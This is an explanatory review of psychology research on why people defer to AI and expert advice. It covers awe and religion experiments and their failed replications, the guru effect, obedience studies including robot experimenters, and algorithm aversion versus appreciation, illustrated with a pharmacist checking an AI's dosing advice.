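One series of experiments seemed to show that a feeling closely related to awe makes people more open to AI. *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (Karataş and Cutright, 2023) reports eight experiments with 2,462 people. Participants led to think about God were more willing to consider an AI's recommendations on matters from films and food to mutual funds and dental procedures. In one experiment, participants wrote about what God meant to them. According to the Fuqua School of Business's *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*, patients in another experiment heard either religious or secular music in a dental clinic's waiting room.

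Karataş and Cutright's explanation is that thinking about God makes people feel small, and feeling small reminds them that humans make mistakes, so they rely less on human advisers. On this account, AI advice becomes more appealing mainly because people trust human advice less. Cutright told the business school that in many situations the choice between human and AI advice became "closer to 50/50", but did not become a preference for AI. The researchers also tested whether people are more open to AI because it seems as mysterious as God, which would have supported a role for perceived incomprehensibility, and found no support for this. They reported a matching pattern in the use of robo-advisers (automated investment services) among 53,563 people in 21 countries.

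In *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) reran the five online experiments, following the original procedures closely, and found that the overall effect of thinking about God on reliance on AI was statistically indistinguishable from zero. FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, lists the first four effects as correlations of 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00. A correlation of 0.03 means that thinking about God accounted for less than a thousandth of the variation in people's choices.

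In *Reply to Moore et al* (2024), Karataş and Cutright proposed that the effect might appear in some samples and not in others because participants differed in how well they followed the instruction to think about God and in what they already thought of AI. Both explanations are plausible, since someone who puts little effort into thinking about God has hardly had the intended experience, and someone who already likes AI has little aversion to lose. But neither is enough by itself to restore confidence in the original finding. People who follow an instruction carefully differ from people who don't, so selecting them afterwards loses part of the benefit of random assignment. It would be more convincing if researchers specified the conditions in advance and found the effect under them in a new experiment. Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments, and they say they can't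 identify why the effects failed to appear.

Other studies give little reason to expect that thinking about God makes people readier to rely on AI. *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* reports that an earlier finding that reminders of God make people take more risks also failed to replicate in two experiments with 1,104 people. In *How Thinking About God Transforms Self Recognition and AI Preferences*, Hitsuwari, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) ran two studies in Japan in which people wrote about either God or daily activities. In both, writing about God made people feel smaller, but it did not change how imperfect they thought humans were or their preferences about AI, measured through ratings of AI-generated art and investment decisions. The studies had only 168 and 120 participants, so they could have missed a modest effect.

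In the Japanese study, writing about God made people feel small, but the second step of the explanation did not follow. This damages the explanation more than if people had not felt small, because that could have been blamed on the writing task. However, Hitsuwari and colleagues suggest that culture explains the result, since many people in Japan see the divine as intimate and close to equal rather than as an absolute power.

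In three studies, *Feeling powerful and less emotional* (2026) found almost the opposite, that people who felt more powerful were less averse to AI services in medicine, finance and dating. The proposed explanation is that feeling powerful makes people rely less on emotion when they decide. Feeling small and feeling powerful could both make people more open to AI for different reasons, but a theory that explains this openness mainly by feeling small would not have predicted the result. The case that awe makes people more open to AI by making them feel small is currently weak.

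### AI as a divine authority

In the God experiments, the vast thing was God and the AI was only the adviser. Some people see the AI itself as something like a god, and we might expect them to defer to it more. Wang and Huang (2026), in *To ask is human, to answer divine*, propose how this might happen. In their model, people who want to explore or affirm who they are compare themselves with an AI that seems to know everything, and the comparison leads them to feel awe and see the AI as divine. Continued use gives them new abilities but may also make them doubt themselves or feel like impostors. That self-doubt would distinguish awe at an AI from awe at a landscape, but Wang and Huang offer untested propositions and have no data on whether these users check the AI's answers less.

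*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 695 Americans in two studies. People who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often, which is a measure of the authority they give AI. The correlations were 0.31 and 0.33. The link remained after adjusting for age, education, income, social status and politics.

Most of this link seems to have little to do with reverence for AI. Religious participants also sought moral advice more often from 13 kinds of source that were neither AI nor religious, and this general habit accounted for about 70% of the link in the first study and 45% in the second. The belief that chatbots are trusted authorities on moral questions accounted for a little over a fifth of the link in each study. That share is uncertain, because in the second study religious behaviour no longer clearly predicted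 the belief once Zheng and colleagues adjusted for demographic differences (p = 0.178). General respect for authority made no separate contribution.

Like Tully and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues measured everything at one time by questionnaire, so they can't show what causes what. They also say that asking a chatbot for moral advice does not imply following it. Someone who consults a sister, a friend and a priest as well as a chatbot has more chances to notice bad advice than someone who consults only one of them. Religious people also don't all feel warmly towards AI. *God or the Machine?*, which draws on surveys of 1,021 Chileans and 411 religious Americans, links personal religiosity to negative attitudes such as anxiety about AI.

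A few people go much further and believe a chatbot is a supernatural being. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) describes an analysis of 43 cases of what the press calls AI psychosis, in which conversations with AI reinforced delusions. Some of the users believed they were in contact with the universe or a higher power. People without signs of paranoia or delusion can also hold spiritual beliefs about AI, as Treasure (2025) discusses in *From chatbots to astral intelligences*. People who think a chatbot speaks for the universe presumably don't check what it tells them. But researchers chose these cases because they were striking, so the cases can't show how common such deference is or whether ordinary admiration leads to it.

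### Making AI seem magical

An experiment in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (2023) has part of the design needed to test whether awe at AI changes behaviour, though it was not about awe or advice. The researchers randomly assigned 1,400 people to read about three advances either in AI or in other sciences, matched by field, such as medicine or agriculture. They suspected that people see AI, like God, as operating outside the laws of nature. Reading about AI lowered people's religious conviction, so even a short text about what AI can do may shift beliefs unrelated to technology.

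The closest test is in an appendix to the paper by Tully and colleagues. They randomly assigned 1,032 US adults to read one of two descriptions of AI-generated music. One presented it as enchanting and inexplicable, and included the phrase "magic and awe-inducing nature of AI", while the other presented it as fast, reliable and efficient. Participants then rated how likely they would be to have an AI write a song for a friend's birthday.

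The magical description had no detectable effect on willingness. The estimated effect was 0.02 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.22 to 0.27), so the description could have raised willingness by about a quarter of a point at most. As Tully and colleagues had expected, lower literacy clearly predicted greater willingness only in the group that read the magical description, but chance could easily have produced the difference between the groups (p = 0.382).

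This result is weak evidence against an effect of awe. Tully and colleagues do not report whether the magical description made anyone feel awe, and one paragraph of advertising copy may well not have. Both descriptions also praised the AI, so the experiment had no neutral group. The result is a bigger problem for the commercial advice based on this research. Tully and colleagues suggest that companies selling to people with low AI literacy may benefit from promoting "an aura of magic", while warning against exploiting them, and Cutright suggested that businesses could use awe-inducing reminders of how small people are. But the only experiment here that promoted AI as magical found no benefit, and the experiments behind Cutright's suggestion have failed to replicate.

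No experiment appears to have induced awe at an AI in some participants but not others and then measured whether they checked its output. The birthday song study could not have tested this, even with a stronger description, because a song has no correct answer to check it against.

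## Why do people defer to experts they cannot follow?

Long before AI existed, people had to decide whether to believe experts they couldn't follow, and psychologists have studied how they do it. Some research suggests that obscurity can make a trusted expert more persuasive, but other research suggests that it more often puts people off.

### The guru effect

Readers usually hold obscure writing against its author. The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber, in *The Guru Effect* (2010), argued that they make an exception for intellectual gurus, whose work they tend to judge profound when they have failed to grasp it. The process has five steps:

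1. A reader has some reason to trust an author, such as the admiration of people the reader respects.
2. The reader comes to a passage that makes no sense. A competent author presumably had a point, so the reader decides that the idea is difficult rather than that the writing is bad.
3. The reader looks for a meaning important enough to justify the effort.
4. The reader finds one, or feels close to finding one, and gives the author credit for it, although much of it may be the reader's own work.
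5. The reader tells other people how deep the author is, which gives the next reader more reason to trust the author.

Reasonable people can defer to experts they cannot follow. Physics textbooks are hard to read but worth the effort, and it is sensible to try authors whom other people recommend. But admirers who rely on one another's opinions look as if they had each judged the work independently. Suppose 50 students admire a philosopher, but 45 of them do so because the others do. A new student hears 50 recommendations, but they reflect only five independent judgments. Sperber argues that admiration can keep growing this way until it far exceeds what the work deserves.

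### Experiments with meaningless content

In 1996, the physicist Alan Sokal got a deliberately nonsensical paper published in the journal *Social Text*. A single hoax can't show what the editors would have done with a clearer paper, so an experiment is more informative. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees and experience of reading research to rate the quality of two real abstracts from 0 to 100. One was about food-sharing among foragers, and the other was about how a prison record affects job prospects. Eriksson picked one of the two at random and added a sentence, containing an equation, about a mathematical model of "sequential effects". The sentence came from an unrelated paper on reaction times and made no sense in either abstract.

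| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |
| All | 200 | +4.7 |

People who had read more than 100 research reports favoured the equation at least as much as those who had read between 10 and 100. Mathematical training may have weakened this preference, although Eriksson points out that people with science degrees differ from others in ways besides their mathematical training.

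Readers also learned from the added sentence that the researchers had built a model, which sounds like extra work. Someone who skipped the equation might reasonably have given the researchers some credit for that work. A third version that mentioned the model without symbols would have shown how much the equation itself contributed.

The best-known experiments of this type used irrelevant neuroscience. Weisberg and colleagues (2008) gave people descriptions of psychological phenomena, each with either a good explanation or a bad one that merely restated the finding. One phenomenon was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency to overestimate how many others know a fact one knows oneself. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to another person's point of view, while the bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some versions added that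 brain scans had linked the effect to circuitry in the frontal lobe, which does not help explain it.

Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) recount in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* that mentioning brain circuitry made bad explanations more satisfying to 81 novices and to 22 students on a neuroscience course. For 48 experts, it did not make bad explanations more satisfying, and it made good ones less satisfying.

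Väth and colleagues ran a similar experiment online with 430 people, whose expertise ranged from no high-school diploma to a professorship in neuroscience. Adding irrelevant neuroscience to explanations again raised their ratings mainly among people with less expertise. But participants overall were not very good at recognising empty explanations. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated good explanations 0.89 on average and bad ones 0.20.

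A meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin of 60 experiments with about 13,800 people found a small but reliable effect among laypeople. The effect was larger on how satisfied people were with an explanation and how well they felt they understood it than on mock jury verdicts or ratings of how convincing an argument was. Irrelevant technical detail in an AI's report might therefore do more to make a pharmacist feel that she understands a dose than to make her approve it.

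It is also doubtful that incomprehensibility causes the effect. Early reports that pictures of brains persuade people did not replicate (Farah and Hook, 2013, *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*). In four experiments with 385 students, irrelevant neuroscience text made explanations more appealing, and adding a brain image made no further difference (Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues, 2015, *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*). Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015, *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*) also concluded that images are not the source of the effect, and found that jargon such as "fMRI" worked no better than a plain mention of brain scans.

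One explanation is that people like accounts that refer to something more basic, such as the brain in psychology or atoms in chemistry. If so, the extra neuroscience appeals to people because they think they understand it, which is nearly the opposite of the guru effect.

### Nonsense from a scientist and from a guru

*The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects* (Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) tested how much the source of a statement affects its credibility. Each of 10,195 people in 24 countries read two meaningless statements, one randomly attributed to a scientist, pictured with a chalkboard, and the other to a spiritual guru, pictured with stars.

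People rated the scientist's nonsense statement an average of 0.70 points more credible than the guru's on a seven-point scale. The scientist's average rating was higher in all 24 countries and among both religious and non-religious people, though the gap was smaller among the very religious. About 76% of participants rated the scientist's statement at or above the midpoint of the scale, compared with 55% for the guru's.

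These percentages make people look more gullible than they probably were. The median rating was the midpoint, which many participants may have chosen because they had no idea whether the statement was true. Nothing was at stake, and it was sensible not to judge a meaningless sentence. The experiment also had no anonymous statements, so we can't tell whether the scientist gained credibility or the guru lost it. However, Hoogeveen and colleagues cite another study in which people found nonsense more profound when it was attributed to a famous name, such as Aristotle or the Dalai Lama, than when it was unattributed.

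Sperber's third step implies that readers work harder on a trusted author's obscure words. Participants did spend longer on the scientist's statement, but they remembered its words no better, and the median times were 28.3 and 27.0 seconds, a difference too small to suggest much searching for hidden meaning.

None of these experiments tests the guru effect directly, because none varies both trust in the author and the obscurity of the statement. Eriksson varied the obscurity but named no author, while Hoogeveen and colleagues varied the author but kept every statement obscure. A direct test would present the same claim in clear and obscure versions, under trusted and unknown names. If Sperber is right, obscurity should help the trusted author and hurt the unknown one.

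### Obedience to authority

An overseer may also approve an output without believing it, because refusing feels impossible. The psychologist Stanley Milgram ran the classic experiments on this kind of pressure in the 1960s. An experimenter told participants to give a man an electric shock each time he made a mistake in a memory task. The shocks rose in 30 steps of 15 volts to an apparently lethal 450 volts. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 participants (65%) continued to the end, as Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022) recount in *Engaged followership and toxic science*.

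Milgram argued that people facing an authority can enter an *agentic state*, in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes and no longer feel responsible for what they do. Other psychologists object that participants clearly noticed the man's suffering and were distressed by it. Birney and colleagues instead favour *engaged followership*, the view that people continue because they identify with the scientific purpose and trust the experimenter to serve it. Full obedience fell to 48% when Milgram moved from Yale to commercial premises, and to 20% when the experimenter had no academic affiliation. In later interviews, 11 of 46 participants volunteered that the experiment's importance had convinced them to go on.

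The experimenter's script provides another argument for engaged followership. When participants hesitated, the experimenter had four set replies, which began as requests and ended with an order. The requests usually worked, but participants always refused after the order, which is odd if they saw themselves as mere instruments. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025), which defends Milgram's account, replies that a polite request from an authority can feel like a command. It adds that the final order told participants they had no choice, which broke an earlier promise that they could leave whenever they liked.

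Birney and colleagues tested whether the prestige of a science affects obedience. In their online task, participants chose an insulting adjective for each of 30 groups in photographs, starting with the Ku Klux Klan and ending with a family walking in a park. They could stop at any point. The researchers told some participants that the study was neuroscience and others that it was social science.

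In the first study, with 198 postgraduates, the neuroscience group completed 22.8 pictures on average and the social science group 18.1. The second study found a much smaller difference, 27.5 against 25.8 (p = 0.043). But this result depended on excluding 124 of the 520 participants, whose comments left it unclear whether they had understood the task. With everyone included, the effect disappeared. The third study, with 382 people, found no difference either.

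Birney and colleagues suggest that the pandemic had raised the standing of social science by their third study, in December 2020. Participants did rate social science and neuroscience as equally important, though they still considered neuroscience "harder". Birney and colleagues reasoned that people who saw the study as more scientific should still complete more pictures, whatever they had heard about its field. In their fourth study, with 306 people, the correlation between how scientific people found the study and how many pictures they completed was 0.01, so there was practically no overall relationship. Birney and colleagues emphasise indirect links instead, for example that people who found the study more scientific were happier to have taken part, and happier people completed more pictures.

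An experiment much closer to Milgram's also counts against the idea that prestige matters. In *Doubting the power of prestige*, Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025) used simulated shocks and varied whether the study took place at a university and whether its purpose was scientific or commercial. Neither made a significant difference to obedience. The prestige of science may contribute to obedience in some settings, but experiments so far haven't established that it does.

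People may also obey because defying someone to their face is unpleasant, even if they feel no awe and don't believe that person knows best. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* cites a comparison of variations on Milgram's experiment. In variations where participants could stop without directly confronting the experimenter, about 11% obeyed fully on average, compared with about 55% where they could not. In an experiment by Dariusz Dolinski, with 40 people in each of four conditions, participants obeyed more when the experimenter was physically present and less when the learner was.

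### Orders from a robot

In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) replaced the experimenter with a robot. They used a shortened procedure with ten switches, ending at 150 volts, and tested 20 people with the robot and 20 with a professor. The news service Science in Poland reported that 18 of the 20 people in each group pressed all ten switches.

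With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 10 or 15 percentage points. It also can't show that people regarded the robot as an authority in its own right. The robot followed the researchers' script in their laboratory, so participants could have obeyed it because they trusted the researchers.

*Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025), a later experiment, did find a difference between robot and human supervisors of tedious work. Obedience was 63% under the robot and 75% under the person, according to SWPS University, where the researchers work, and people supervised by the robot also worked more slowly. A robot can evidently get people to do things, but these experiments give no evidence that it has more authority than a human in the same role.

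Science in Poland also mentions research on evacuating a burning building, in which most people followed a robot towards a dark room with no visible exit. This is closer to deference than the shock experiments are, because people apparently trusted the robot's directions despite what they could see. Someone in an unfamiliar building may still reasonably assume that an emergency robot is programmed with the layout.

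### The case for vigilance

Sperber also worked with Hugo Mercier and others to develop the main argument that people are not so easily fooled. In *Epistemic vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010), they propose that humans have mental mechanisms for avoiding misinformation. People assess the source by asking whether the speaker is competent and honest, and assess the content by comparing it with what they already believe.

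Their argument is evolutionary. If listeners believed everything, speakers could gain by deceiving them, and listeners would eventually do better to ignore speech altogether. Communication has survived, so listeners must be filtering what they hear. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, adds that this filtering is a large part of why speakers are honest at all. The advice-taking experiments described earlier fit this view, since people on average moved less than halfway towards an adviser's estimate, even when they had reason to think the adviser was good.

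The argument for epistemic vigilance is about what people do in general, and vigilance has a weak point, because a listener can't compare a claim with existing beliefs without understanding it. The listener can then assess only the source, so someone who seems competent and well-meaning can persuade a listener to accept nonsense even when the listener's vigilance is working normally. Epistemic vigilance is therefore compatible with the guru effect, which Sperber also proposed.

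Technical language can also make readers more critical. Väth and colleagues repeated the "curse of knowledge" exercise with biology and biochemistry students for more than a decade, and 887 students each rated one explanation from −2 to 2. The good explanation averaged 0.83 on its own but only 0.28 with irrelevant neuroscience added. The bad one scored about zero with or without it. The exercise used only one example, and results varied a lot from year to year, but the neuroscience clearly didn't impress these students. Väth and colleagues also cite research on jargon and health communication to support their view that plain language is ultimately more effective than pompous language.

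Prior beliefs about a conclusion matter too. In two experiments, Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, had people read a newspaper article about a neuroscience study. People rated the study as sounder and its neuroscience as more persuasive when the result agreed with their views than when it didn't. Similarly, a pharmacist who already suspects that a dose is too high may be unpersuaded by the pages of modelling that support it.

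### When does obscurity raise trust?

A reader's prior belief in the source's competence seems to matter most. One way it can work is by keeping an expert's passage credible even when its obscurity counts against it. Suppose a reader thinks a passage is either sound or empty. Before reading it, the reader puts the odds that it is sound at 9 to 1 if a trusted expert wrote it and 1 to 1 if a stranger did. If the passage is incomprehensible, and the reader thinks empty passages are twice as likely as sound ones to be so, the odds halve in both cases. The expert's passage goes from a 90% chance of being sound to 82%, and the stranger's from 50% to 33%.

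If the reader instead thinks sound passages are twice as likely as empty ones to be incomprehensible, as may be true in advanced mathematics, incomprehensibility doubles the odds that a passage is sound. The probability rises to 95% for the expert's passage and 67% for the stranger's. (All the figures are invented.) Whether obscurity raises or lowers trust therefore depends on what the reader thinks causes it. In Sperber's account, that judgment also depends on trust, because readers blame the difficulty on the subject when they admire the author and on the author when they don't.

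People who trust a source for its good record may be reasoning well when they accept an answer they cannot understand, which is a question for the philosophy of justified deference. But if being unable to understand the answer makes them more confident in it, they need a further reason to think that good answers are hard to understand. Expertise helps because experts can often tell whether the subject is difficult or only the wording is.

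### Chatbots as oracles

The anthropologist Webb Keane and the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro argue that people are tempted to treat chatbots as oracles because they cannot see how chatbots work. Someone who consults a human expert can usually learn something about the expert's training, interests and reasons. A chatbot's answer comes without this background. The survey respondents who thought that AI seemed to conjure answers out of thin air described much the same impression.

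Hidden workings can't fully explain deference, though. Most people don't know how a pocket calculator finds a square root, but they don't revere it. Chatbots, unlike calculators, answer in ordinary language and take questions about marriage, illness, and right and wrong, which people traditionally brought to oracles. Karataş and Cutright's experiments also did not support the idea that mystery itself makes people more open to AI advice.

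The guru effect applies to chatbots less well than the comparison with oracles suggests, because a guru's words are obscure, while a chatbot's are usually clear and only the process behind them is hidden. A clear answer leaves the reader no hidden meaning to credit to the machine. The reader can also compare it with existing beliefs, so vigilance towards content can still work. An AI is most like a guru when its output is itself too difficult to follow, as with the pages of modelling behind the pharmacist's dose. If she has heard colleagues praise the system, she may take the difficulty as a sign of its sophistication, even though they may know no more about its accuracy than she does.

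The pressure to obey may also carry over to AI indirectly. People can reject a chatbot's answer without confronting anyone, so the discomfort that kept some of Milgram's participants giving shocks should mostly be absent. But if the hospital expects staff to follow the AI, a pharmacist who overrules it may have to face her manager and justify her decision.

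## Do people trust AI advice more than human advice?

People who can't judge a piece of advice can still consider its source. Psychologists have run many experiments on whether people treat advice differently when it comes from a machine. Two well-known papers from the 2010s seem to disagree, with one describing people abandoning algorithms and the other describing people preferring them.

### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

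In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 2,367 people to bet on forecasts made by either a person or a statistical model. Three of the five studies used forecasts of how well real business students had done, based on information such as test scores and interview quality. The other two used forecasts of how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's for the students and 90–97% larger for the states.

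In four of the studies, Dietvorst and colleagues varied what participants saw before choosing whether the model's forecasts or the human forecasts would determine their bonus. One group saw the model's forecasts next to the right answers, another saw the human forecasts that way, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. In all four studies, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. Most people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, and in three of the four studies even those people were reliably less willing to choose it than people who had never seen it perform.

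Seeing the model's results, including its mistakes, lowered confidence in the model in every study, but seeing the human results, which also included mistakes, lowered confidence in the human in only one.

People also began with expectations that were far too high. In the largest study, those who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only about 6. People who had seen it perform still expected about 15. They made worse bets despite their more accurate beliefs about the model, because they turned to human forecasts, which were worse than the model's.

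### The same advice under two labels

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people the same advice under different labels. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then saw the advice "163 pounds", which was one pound too low. Some read that this was the average guess of earlier participants, and the others read that an algorithm had calculated it from those guesses. Both descriptions were true, since taking an average is a simple algorithm.

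The table shows the weight of advice in this experiment and four others.

| Task | Advice labelled as an algorithm's | Advice labelled as human |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a man's weight | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predicting songs' chart positions | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting romantic attraction | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Guessing a man's weight, with one other person as the human adviser | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| A visual estimate, with an explanation of how each adviser worked | 0.34 | 0.24 |

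The algorithm had more influence every time, although most participants learned almost nothing about how it worked. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result for romantic attraction. On average, the researchers wrongly expected people to give the human advice more weight.

People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still rely on it too little. In the last experiment in the table, participants knew that the algorithm drew on 314 people's estimates and that the human adviser was one person chosen at random. They should have adopted the algorithm's answer almost completely, but on average they moved only about a third of the way towards it.

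### Why the findings are compatible

The simplest explanation is that Logg and colleagues' participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake. In Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, people who hadn't seen the model perform either preferred it to the human forecaster or were roughly indifferent.

People's willingness to choose an algorithm also depends on whether the alternative is their own judgment or someone else's. When Logg and colleagues gave 403 people the airline task, 88% chose the model when the alternative was another participant's estimate, but only 66% did when it was their own. Their confidence in the model was about the same either way, but they trusted themselves more than they trusted a stranger. This doesn't account for the effect of seeing errors, because Dietvorst and colleagues also found that effect when people chose between the model and another participant.

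Neither paper shows that people trust machines too much, because the machine's advice was generally better than the participants' own judgement, and anyone who followed it blindly would have done very well. But an overseer also has to recognise when following the advice would be a mistake.

If people turn against algorithms after seeing them err, they might be much less likely to turn against an AI whose errors are rare or hard to see. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be more willing to use algorithms in such cases. The pharmacist's AI is of this kind. If she can't follow its modelling, she may mistake some of its errors for successes, and her confidence in it will keep growing. Even visible errors may not stop people from relying on an AI, as when students followed a chatbot they had just watched give four wrong answers.

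### Tasks and expertise

People are more open to algorithms when a question seems to have an objective answer. Logg and colleagues cite earlier work in which people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to a computer system's. Other research found that people conformed more to an AI when counting dots, and more to other people when interpreting the emotions in an abstract image. Logg and colleagues found that people were also open to algorithmic advice about romantic attraction, but they had asked participants to predict how someone else would rate a date, which has a definite answer even though attraction is a matter of taste.

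Expertise can make people discount advice from any source. Logg and colleagues gave the same four questions to 70 US national security professionals and 301 members of the public. The public gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's, while the professionals gave little weight to either kind. When the advice was labelled as an algorithm's, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's. This suggests that relying too little on advice can reduce accuracy, but the accuracy result rests on only three forecasts. For one of them, whether a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack by the end of 2016, the advice was a 12% chance. Sanctions were imposed, so ignoring that advice was not a mistake.

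A pharmacist is also an expert, so she may be more inclined to reject good dosing advice from an AI than the research on awe would suggest. The people who know least don't always give algorithms the most weight, either. In Logg and colleagues' first experiment, people who were better with numbers gave the algorithm more weight. Tully and colleagues found that people with lower AI literacy were more receptive to AI, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the studies measured different skills and different responses to AI.

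### What the meta-analyses found

Recent meta-analyses suggest that people don't generally prefer AI advice to human advice. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 experimental results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI (0.21 standard deviations). They say consumers' resistance changes quickly, depends on context and often results from how researchers study it. Their data cover two decades, so the average may not describe people who now use chatbots every day.

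To explain why the results vary, Qin and colleagues (2025) propose in *AI aversion or appreciation?* that people prefer AI when it seems more capable than humans and the task doesn't seem to need personalisation. In their meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, people favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations when both conditions held, and favoured humans by 0.50 otherwise. For example, according to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, people prefer AI for predicting a product's sales but hesitate to use it for diagnosing skin cancer because they want personal treatment.

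This supports the idea that seeing an AI as superior makes people readier to use it, but only for some tasks. The evidence is indirect, because coders rated how capable AI would seem in each study. It also compares different kinds of task, so it doesn't show whether people become readier to use an AI as they come to think more highly of it.

People involved in the same decision can also disagree about how much personalisation it needs. MIT Sloan points out that a recruiter may see sorting CVs as an impersonal job that AI does well, while applicants see it as very personal. Similarly, a pharmacist may see choosing a dose as a calculation, while the patient wants it chosen by someone who knows them. If so, the person responsible for checking the AI would be more open to it than the person its mistakes would hurt.

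People also act on AI advice less than their attitudes suggest. Qin and colleagues found stronger preferences for AI in measures of attitude than of behaviour. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes another meta-analysis with a similar pattern. People who only evaluated advice showed no clear preference, but those who had to decide whether to follow it preferred human advice. That preference was weaker when the decision felt remote or had little to do with them. These results call for caution about the studies of awe at AI, which mostly measured attitudes.

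### Claims of superior accuracy

An AI company can affect how capable its product seems by advertising its accuracy. Jones and colleagues cite several experiments in which people relied more on systems that were described as more accurate or that they had seen perform more accurately. This fits Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis of research on advice in general, in which the only factor that independently predicted how much weight people gave advice was information suggesting how good the adviser was.

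Calling a system an expert may also increase trust in its advice. Logg and colleagues describe experiments from the 1990s in which people agreed more with the same argument about a logic problem when it came from an "expert system" than when it came from a human. This preference persisted after people saw the system make mistakes, unlike the preference for Dietvorst and colleagues' model.

However, people don't always believe claims of superiority. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) had 373 people read ten short accounts of events such as operations and car accidents, half of them deceptive. A fictitious AI rated each account from −50 (confident it was a lie) to +50 (confident it was true), and participants then rated it themselves on the same scale. Some learned that the AI was 54% accurate and others that it was 89% accurate,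 and the ratings they saw were right about that often.

The higher accuracy figure made people follow the AI only slightly more closely. When the AI called an account a lie, people's ratings were on average 17 points closer to "true" than the AI's if they had the 89% AI, and 22 points closer if they had the 54% AI. That five-point difference on a 100-point scale is small, given that the 54% AI does little better than chance.

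Participants did not seem to accept that the AI was better than they were. They later rated its performance against their own on a scale from 1 (the AI was better) to 10 (they were better). Those with the 89% AI averaged 5.95, slightly in their own favour, even though laypeople generally do no better than chance at detecting lies. People who rated themselves more highly also departed further from the AI's ratings.

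### Confident accusations

Confident predictions can make people check less carefully, but Loconte and colleagues report that people followed the AI less closely when it was confident, especially when it accused someone of lying. The researchers had expected confidence to make people follow the accurate AI more closely. They suggest that people assume others are honest and worry about the social consequences of a false accusation.

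The rating scale could explain part of this result even if participants don't dislike confidence. A participant might ignore the AI and rate every account +20, or probably true. That rating would be 25 points from an accusation of −5 and 65 points from one of −45, so the participant would seem to reject confident accusations despite paying no attention to them. The gap would grow less for verdicts of "true", from 15 points for a hesitant +5 to 25 points for a confident +45. Loconte and colleagues found a similar asymmetry, in which people departed further from accusations as confidence rose, but not from verdicts of "true".

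People did use the AI's advice to some extent, because those with the better AI detected lies better. Loconte and colleagues measured this by the probability that people would rate a random true account higher than a random false one, so 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.76 for people with the 89% AI and 0.57 for people with the 54% AI. But the 89% AI scored 0.90 by itself, so people made its judgements considerably worse when they adjusted them. Similarly, in an earlier lie-detection study, an algorithm was 69% accurate alone but no better than chance after people revised its verdicts.

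The experiment did not pay participants for accuracy or tell them what would happen to someone they called a liar. They also saw the AI's rating whether they wanted it or not, which may have affected how often they followed it. Loconte and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which people who had asked to see a lie-detection algorithm's verdicts were more likely to follow its accusations than people who saw them automatically. People who ask for an AI's verdict may already trust it more, and people who consult chatbots have usually chosen to do so.

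### Machines, tools and companions

How an AI is described can also change what people think it is. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2026), Chen, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned 470 people to watch either no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long, about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. One video explained how the models work, another presented them as tools, and the third presented them as companions.

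Participants then rated how much such models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions and feeling tired. The average rating was 2.76 out of 7 among people who watched the companion video, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. The video raised ratings of both cognitive and emotional capacities. Although people who watched it rated the models' mental capacities higher, they trusted the models' output less than people who watched the tool video did (4.31 compared with 4.77).

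In a second experiment, 604 people answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious AI called Theta. One question asked whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half, including both right and wrong ones, contradicted themselves. Participants' final answers matched Theta's about 75% of the time, and the videos had no detectable effect on this overall rate. Participants agreed with about 80% of Theta's wrong answers and 71% of its right ones, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.056). Each question had two options, so some people would have chosen the same wrong answer without Theta's help.

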